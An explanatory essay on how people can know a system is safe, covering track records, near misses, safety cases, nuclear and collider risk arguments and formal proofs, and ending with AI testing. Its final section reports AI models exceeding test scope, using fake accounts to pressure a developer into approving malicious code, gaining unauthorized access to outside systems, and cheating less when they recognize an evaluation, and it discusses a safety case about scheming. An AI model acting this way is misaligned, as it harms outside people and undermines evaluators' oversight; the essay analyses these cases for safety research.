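Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where it snows every winter. It also said it was testing a new model of car and was about to start driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. The cars' record in Phoenix is some evidence about how they will drive in Denver, but not about how they will handle ice. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody had a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software, or two environments, are for the purpose of using a record from one to predict performance in the other.

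A small change can make a long record nearly irrelevant. Airlines had flown the Boeing 737 for half a century when two aircraft of a new version, the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace the crashes to a failure to deal with the hazard of a faulty sensor. The older 737s did not have MCAS, so their millions of flights had not tested it. De Havilland made a related mistake when it judged new Comet cabins by a test section that earlier pressure tests had strengthened.

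### When luck looks like success

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, examined how NASA had judged the risk in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

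The 24 safe flights could hardly have shown whether the engineers or the managers were right. By the rule of three, they ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8. The probability of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', so the record favored the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

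The details of the safe flights were better evidence. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three, because in an experiment the ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. Feynman answered that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage, the engineers have misunderstood something about the bridge, and they can't assume the next crack will stop in the same place. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot doesn't make the next one safe.

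NASA could also have learned from the damage that cold weather was a risk. The commission found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger took off at about 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch. When managers discussed the temperature the night before, they compared only the flights with damage, some of which had been warm, and saw no clear pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights, all of which were warm, are included.

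A near miss is an event that could easily have been an accident. Suppose an infusion pump starts to deliver a wrong dose 20 times in 1,000 uses, and a nurse stops it each time. If nurses catch nine in ten of these errors on average, the hospital should expect about two overdoses per 1,000 uses. The chance of catching all 20 was only about 12%, so the hospital was lucky. If a manager records all 1,000 uses as successes, the record won't show the 20 near misses.

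Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included NASA staff, read about a manager called Chris who skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure, although Chris had made the same decisions each time.

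In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same figure for the chance of damage. Later work with Matthew Cronin suggests that people tend to become more careful when the description of a near miss stresses how close the disaster came.

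People can also read too much into near misses. After an accident, investigators almost always find earlier incidents that look like warnings. To learn whether those incidents predicted the accident, they have to check whether similar systems that never failed had as many, just as NASA needed to look at the undamaged flights.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Nobody could find in their own past a disaster that would have killed everyone or prevented humans from evolving, whereas car crashes leave people alive to count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate the risk of such disasters, for example very large asteroid impacts.

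Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 planets like Earth. Observers later exist on all 500 planets that escaped, but on only 50 of those that were struck. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. If observers took their own history as a fair sample, they would conclude that the risk was about 9% when it was 50%. The error is larger for deadlier catastrophes and almost disappears for smaller disasters, which nearly always leave observers.

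In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the historical record is biased in this way. Suppose that a catastrophe leaves no observers, and that the people on one planet are trying to decide between two theories. Under the first, the catastrophe strikes 1% of planets like theirs, and under the second, 50%. Given that they exist, they were certain to find a clean history under either theory, so that history alone seems to favor neither. But their existence may also be evidence. Out of 1,000 such planets, observers would exist on 990 if the first theory is true and on 500 if the second is, a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of the lower risk. An astronomer watching from a safe distance would get the same ratio from seeing that the planet had escaped. If the people may treat their own existence as evidence, their clean history counts as much as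 any other clean record.

Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose a prisoner survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. She could not have observed her own death, but it still seems reasonable for her to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Other philosophers hold that people should take their existence as given and ask only what they would then expect to observe.

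For some risks, scientists can avoid the question by using evidence that would exist even if no one on Earth had survived. For example, the Moon has passed through the same region of space as Earth for billions of years, and no impact there could have wiped out the people who now count its craters.

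## What would it take to know that a system is safe?

No airliner flies enough hours before approval for its record to show that its systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators approve airliners anyway, and the safety record of commercial flying suggests that they usually have good grounds. Those grounds are mostly engineers' explanations of how a system works, what could go wrong with it and what prevents that. Such explanations can be good enough for regulators to know that a system is safe, even if they leave some uncertainty.

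### Knowledge without certainty

Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that people who call a system safe and can support this with a safety case are claiming to know something. The claim is descriptive, meaning it is about whether the system meets the chosen threshold, not what the threshold should be or what anyone should do.

Kaas and Habli have in mind fallible knowledge, which rests on good grounds that don't rule out every possible error. Most everyday knowledge is like this. A traveler who reads the departure board knows which platform her train leaves from, although such boards are sometimes wrong. If the board is wrong today, she only thinks she knows. Similarly, if an engineer claims to know that a system is safe and then finds that its risk is above the threshold, she must withdraw the claim that she knew.

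According to Kaas and Habli, safety claims are fallible because they rest on informal arguments. Unlike a formal proof, an informal argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, and its strength depends on the context.

They think certainty is even less attainable for systems that use AI. Their main example is a system that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. The developers may have chosen its learning method because it works well enough, without fully understanding it, and the system may have learned something other than what they intended. A doctor can see the patient data that goes in and the recommendation that comes out, but often not how the system gets from one to the other. A system trained on patients in London may also misjudge patients in a Tokyo hospital who differ from them.

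These are good reasons to give up on certainty, but nobody was ever certain about a steel rod either. More importantly, they also threaten fallible knowledge to some extent, because engineers who can't follow what happens inside a system have to rely more on tests, despite their limits. Kaas and Habli themselves say that when one AI system affects huge numbers of people, even fallible knowledge of its safety is difficult to establish.

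### True and justified, but lucky

In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier made Dharmottara's point about the mirage with new examples. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (2014) discusses the best-known one. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

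The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose a ventilator has a relief valve that must open before the pressure reaches 40 units. An engineer follows the correct procedure on a test rig with an up-to-date calibration sticker, and the rig shows the valve opening at 28. Nobody has noticed that a knock has left the rig reading 20% low. The valve really opens at 35, so the engineer is right that it is safe, and she has good reasons to believe it. But a dangerous valve that opened at 45 would also have passed, because the rig would have shown 36.

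Kaas and Habli deal with lucky beliefs by requiring that a reliable process produced the belief. This helps, but anyone applying the requirement has to specify the process, because reading test results is generally reliable but reading them from this rig is not. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* considers requiring an "adequate" justification instead, but this would be circular if "adequate" meant only good enough for knowledge.

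The engineers' practical remedy is to leave a margin. If the engineer accepted only valves that read below 30, the faulty rig would pass only valves that open below 37.5, all of which are acceptable. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, would then call her belief "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been false. This is a different sense of "safe" from the one that applies to the valve.

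### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object. Evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument connects the evidence to the claim.

For an infusion pump, the main claim might be that trained nurses on a certain ward will cause an overdose with it less than once in a million uses. The argument could divide this into the claims that the engineers have found every way the pump could cause an overdose and that all of these together are rare enough. Test reports and design documents would support both.

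In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. If the engineers have dealt with five hazards, the step to "the pump is safe" is deductive only if they add the claim that there are no others. That claim may be hard to support, but writing it down lets a reviewer see that the case depends on it.

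They also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite. In one of their examples, engineers run random tests and need a way to judge whether each result is correct. They have checked this method of judging on an earlier version of the system, but some of the system's requirements have changed since. The earlier check would have gone just as well whether or not the method can judge the new requirements correctly, so it is no evidence that it can. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring the weight of evidence e for a claim c as

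[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A clean search with a detection power of 90% and no false alarms has a weight of (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.82, and one with no detection power has a weight of zero. In most cases, though, the proposal is for engineers to judge the weight informally as low, medium or high.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine the case. Some defeaters undercut the evidence, such as "the rig reads 20% low". Others contradict a claim, such as a report that the pump has already given somebody an overdose. The engineers must either show that the defeater is mistaken or change the pump or the case to deal with it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a rule for defeaters that an investigation can neither confirm nor refute. The claim they target stays "unsupported", though it may still be true.

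People can also use defeaters to make a weak case look strong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about superficial ones that only inflate confidence. A company might list 20 feeble objections to its own case and refute them all. The paper recommends recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, so reviewers can check the reasoning.

Bloomfield and Rushby think a safety case should be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if people have examined and accepted them. The engineer with the faulty rig would not meet this standard, because if she learned that the rig was miscalibrated, she would have to withdraw her conclusion until she retested the valve.

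It is hard to tell when a case meets the standard. In the 2020 paper, a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts that its authors don't know about. Read strictly, this disqualifies every case. In their later paper on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby require that we be unable to conceive of any new information that would change our judgment. That is easier to meet, but partly because people with less imagination will think of fewer things that could change their judgment. The Castle Bravo designers might have met it. One defense is to have somebody write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion, since a person trying to show that a pump is dangerous will probably think of more ways it could be.

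AI makes safety cases harder to write. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional cases relied on precise specifications and designs that stayed fixed, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice. Someone who knew the product was safe last month may then know much less about whether it is safe now. AI developers, including Google DeepMind, have nevertheless begun to write safety cases for their models.

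### How reasons make a short record worth more

A good safety case can partly make up for a lack of operating experience. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knows almost nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing should give it only a 9% chance of lasting another 10n hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why engineers with a strong safety case can give it a much higher chance.

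Suppose the case justifies 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never fail dangerously. After n hours without a dangerous failure, the probability of another 10n such hours is at least 96%, whatever the failure rate would be if there were a fault. A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have shown up in the first n hours, and one that caused only rare failures would probably not show up in the next 10n. An aircraft maker that needs confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service could therefore test for 10,000 hours, then use the experience of the first year to support confidence in the second.

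Most of the 96% comes from the 95% the engineers started with, so the result is only as reliable as their safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the method can be used for many AI systems, because nobody understands them well enough to justify that much confidence before testing.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

Sometimes people need to know that a disaster won't happen before they have any track record to rely on. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might make the air hot enough to fuse atomic nuclei in it. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the entire atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe found unjustified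 assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave a fuller analysis in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test.

The report compares how fast fusion between nitrogen nuclei adds energy to hot air with how fast the air's electrons lose energy as radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss. The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. The report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that only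 bombs far larger than those under consideration could make the air that hot.

The physicists could therefore not know the true reaction rate and still have good grounds for saying that the air would not burn, because that held for every rate they thought possible. But this kind of reasoning depends on getting the range of possibilities right, and at Castle Bravo the actual yield was far outside the range the designers had given.

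Bethe also made a simpler argument in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020. Bethe argued that the center of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, is much hotter than the material around an exploding atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions must therefore be rarer near the bomb than in the star, which takes billions of years to burn.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) calls the Los Alamos refutation fairly definitive, though the refutation left open a remote chance that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way and gave no probability of a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have called off the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent can't see how any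 meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and said it was far too large.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its proton collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) answered in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times with at least as much energy as an LHC collision. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs.

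This argument faces an obvious objection. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast and might leave the Earth before it does any harm. But the LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole created there might be slow enough to remain in the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues expected a tiny black hole to decay almost immediately, partly because it could turn back into the kinds of particles that formed it. If that was wrong, most black holes produced by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have slowed them down and trapped them. Uncharged ones might pass through the Earth, but extremely dense stars would have trapped even those. The Earth, the Sun and these stars have survived, which is evidence that such black holes are not dangerous.

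In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) approve of this structure because each argument still gives some protection if the one before it fails. But they do not think the review should be the final word.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

When a report calculates the probability of a disaster, it assumes that its own argument is sound. A reader should also allow for the possibility that it isn't. Ord and colleagues give the formula

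P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case she would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. Her overall credence in a disaster should then be

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about 1 in 10 million. This is 100 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

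A calculation that gave a smaller probability would therefore hardly change the reader's credence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reader replaced 1 in a billion with that number, her credence would still be about 1 in 10 million.

A second argument would help much more. If it were equally reliable and its flaws were independent of the first argument's, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and her credence would fall to about 1 in 900 million. But if both arguments also relied on the same theory, and that theory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, her credence would fall only to about 1 in 90 million.

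The 1 in 1,000 figure is an illustration, but serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The theory behind an argument can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. Even when the theory is right, the model can leave something out, as at Castle Bravo, or somebody can make an arithmetic mistake.

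An earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in an important argument for its safety. Physicists had used the survival of stars and planets to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Like the engineer with the miscalibrated rig, the physicists seem to have been right that the collider was safe, even though their argument had a gap.

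The same formula applies to ordinary engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident its writers are in that claim. Suppose its writers are 95% confident that the system fails no more than once in a billion hours, and there is a 5% chance that it fails once in a million hours instead. The expected rate is then about one failure in 20 million hours, roughly 50 times the rate they claimed.

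The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is unsound. A mistake in a physicist's argument leaves the reader with the estimate she would have made without it, but doesn't make black holes more likely to form. For dropping a pencil, that estimate is practically zero, because nobody can think of a way that could destroy the world. For a new collider, reasonable people's estimates may differ by a factor of thousands. The reader's estimate is her credence, which can differ from the physical chance. If the laws of physics don't allow a collider to create dangerous black holes, the chance that the LHC would create one was always zero.

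### What a proof guarantees

In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the program meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing, as long as somebody has dealt with doubts about the proof's assumptions.

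A well-known example is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein proved that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 will never crash and is free of many common programming errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

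The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), some startup code and 600 lines of low-level code all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the proof still depends on the hardware. In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory that should have been off limits. A proof that an operating system's code is correct can't rule out such a flaw, because the mistake is in the processor.

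The specification can also be wrong. Engineers might prove that a pump always delivers the dose the nurse enters, but the pump would still deliver a fatal dose if the nurse entered one by mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements, as with the 737 MAX. In aviation, then, proofs would mostly strengthen the checking of systems against their requirements, which already works well.

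Language models can now write many proofs about software, which saves much of the labor that seL4 needed. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checking program rejects invalid steps. But people still need to read the specification, because a model could "prove" a pump safe by writing a specification so weak that a dangerous pump would also meet it. Writing a specification for a large AI model is itself a major obstacle, since nobody has an exact definition that separates harmful medical advice from helpful advice.

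### Does Rice's theorem rule out proofs of safety?

Some people argue that proving software safe is impossible in principle, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no general test can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a particular behavioral property, such as never commanding an overdose. This holds for any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack.

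To see why, suppose there were a general test for overdoses. We could use it to find out whether any given program ever stops running. We would write a second program that runs the given one in isolation, where it can't control the pump, and then commands an overdose. The second program would command an overdose only if the given program stopped, so testing the second program for overdoses would show whether the given one stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can determine whether a program stops. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted.

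Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. Suppose every command to a pump passes through one final instruction, which replaces any dose above 10 milliliters per hour with 10. Whatever the rest of the program does, it can't command more than 10, and the proof takes one line. The theorem does mean that any method for checking programs must sometimes answer "don't know" if it always finishes and is never wrong. Engineers can often avoid that answer by writing programs that are easy to prove things about, as the seL4 team did.

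Bloomfield and Rushby call a component like that final instruction a "guard". With a guard, people can know that a system will stay within a limit without understanding the system's most complicated part. A pump's guard can be simple because a dose is just a number, but a self-driving car's guard has to recognize other vehicles and may need AI to do so.

The fact that safety is undecidable in general also doesn't make a program unsafe. The theorem covers all programs, including harmless ones. It rules out a general test for programs that *will* command an overdose too, so the lack of a test is no more a reason to call a program unsafe than to call it safe.

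The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real pump with one kilobyte of memory can be in at most 2⁸¹⁹² states, so a general test is possible in principle. But that number has more than 2,400 digits, so nobody could check all the states one by one.

### Knowing that one knows

The engineer with the faulty rig accepts only valves that read below 30. She could not easily have been wrong about the valves she passes, so on many accounts of knowledge she knows they are safe. But she doesn't know that the rig reads 20% low, and if it had read 30% low, she would have accepted valves that open at almost 43. On these accounts, then, she knows that her valves are safe without knowing that her method is good enough, and so arguably without knowing that she knows. Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. Others, including Timothy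 Williamson, deny this.

The engineer could check the rig against a reference gauge, but then she might wonder whether the gauge is accurate. She can't keep checking each instrument against another forever, and she doesn't need to, because a good instrument can give her knowledge even if she hasn't proved that it is good. But a regulator deciding whether to believe her needs some evidence about the rig, because an engineer who knows and one who only thinks she knows will say the same thing.

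### From one person's knowledge to the public's

The Los Alamos report was classified until 1973, so for 27 years the public could not read an argument available to physicists inside the laboratory. According to Nautilus, few people had heard of the fear before Buck published her interview with Compton in 1959. Many people would have learned of a three in a million chance of destroying the world long before they could read the report, which gave no such figure. Bethe's comparison with the stars was public much earlier than the report, and any physicist could check it.

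People can learn from experts that a collider is safe without following the physics, just as a patient can learn from a doctor that a drug is safe. But an expert's assurance is good evidence only if she would have been less likely to give it had the system been dangerous. Suppose a laboratory would certainly call its collider safe if it were safe, and would have a 90% chance of doing so if it were dangerous. Its assurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and should hardly change anyone's mind. If independent experts would have found and announced a danger 80% of the time, their assurance has a ratio of 0.2 and cuts the odds of danger to a fifth.

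Kent therefore wants experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate about its risks, and wants people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before the experiment begins. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each team criticize the other's work.

RHIC shows how the public can miss a correction. One group of physicists first wrote that the Moon's survival was enough by itself to show that the collider was safe. After Kent criticized this claim, they withdrew it and relied on theoretical arguments, which may well have been sufficient. But Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. A reader who trusted that version would probably have been right that the collider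 was safe, but would have believed it for a reason the physicists no longer accepted.

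## What do tests of today's AI systems establish?

Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe by using a theory of what its collisions produce and by pointing to similar collisions that had already happened in nature. Nobody has a theory of that quality for a large AI model, so developers rely heavily on behavioral tests, in which they give the model a task and look at what it does. Such a test can establish what the model did on that task, but a safety claim is about what it could or would do on other tasks, for other people and with other tools.

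### From the test to the world

However many tasks testers choose, users will give the model different ones, so its pre-release test results do not reliably predict what it does in actual use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research by an international panel of experts, calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

If a model breaks into a computer network even once, it has the ability to do so, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, since the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A model's inclinations depend even more on the situation. A model that follows the rules when nothing is at stake might break them when that is the only way to finish a job.

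In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's generally released models have. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

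Those nine runs show that Mythos 5 could do such things and sometimes would. Nine in 43 is 21%, and the long-run rate on this test probably lies between about 11% and 35%. At a rate of 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But a company that uses a Claude model to answer customers' emails, with the safeguards on, can't infer its own risk from the 21% rate. The evaluation gap can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it will be in use.

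Testers can also be wrong about what they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly, and Claude did have access. The intrusions were real, but they are weaker evidence about Claude's inclinations than they would otherwise be, because a model that attacks what the testers have called a practice target may be doing what they asked.

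### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can lower a test's detection power. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is, just as drivers who slow down only when they see a speed camera will look safer than they are in the camera's records.

Suppose a model would do something dangerous in one in ten of the scenarios it takes to be real. Testers who run 20 scenarios have an 88% chance of seeing the dangerous behavior at least once if the model takes them all to be real. If it recognizes half of them as tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 64%. If it recognizes nine in ten, the chance is 18%. Testers can make up for partial recognition by running more scenarios, but this doesn't help if the model recognizes all of them. Recognition reduces the chance of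 detection even more if the scenarios that allow serious harm are also the ones that look most artificial.

Recognizing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an experiment in which Anthropic measured this. Researchers trained an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. On one test, the retrained model cheated more than the original. When the researchers presented the same test as an evaluation of cheating, the retrained model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the evaluation called for that. Presenting the test this way made little difference to how much the original model cheated.

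We can't tell how much detection power a test has lost from the rate of evaluation awareness alone, because two models could recognize tests equally often and the results could be misleading for only one of them. Rates based on what a model writes also miss cases in which it recognizes a test without mentioning it.

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Good behavior in the test would be expected under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right. To learn more, testers would have to change how realistic the scenario looks and see whether the behavior changes, or find evidence inside the model.

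### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the argument from inability

Tests of ability seem to offer a way around the problem of inclination. If a model can't do something, it doesn't matter whether it would like to. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used this idea in a safety case for their model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted to show that Gemini could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. Their argument had two premises:

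1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is operating in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The researchers based the premise about what severe harm requires on other people's work and their own analysis of threats. They based the premise about Gemini on its results in tests used as proxies for the real abilities.

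*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by an outside team. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The team followed Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases. They read the case independently, listed defeaters for every step, devised their own scenarios in which a model inside Google could do severe harm, and wrote countercases.

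The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claims about Gemini's abilities, but only weak support to those about what it could do in deployment. The main weakness is the premise about what severe harm requires. DeepMind's researchers had reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. They labeled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short analogy and no worked examples.

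The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary checks without any stealth.

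CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used. They had chosen a definition of severe harm that included losses above that amount because DeepMind's paper didn't define the term. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about a model pursuing its own aims. But if one careless change can do as much damage as CrowdStrike's did, a model might need to get only one deliberately harmful change accepted. Even perfect tests of Gemini's stealth would not have fixed this part of the argument.

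The claim itself also had gaps. The reviewers could not tell whether "Gemini 2.5 Pro" meant the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", which might mean one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also gave no indication of when the case would expire, although developers want to give their models some of the abilities DeepMind says Gemini lacks, because they make models more useful.

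The reviewers nevertheless praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do. They could find the weak premise because DeepMind had written it down. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had meant it only as research. None of their objections shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm in secret.

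### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, the company called the overall risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15, raised the rating for the same kind of risk to "low".

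Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", but chose the more cautious rating. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says its claims make the risk very low, but it rates the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty".

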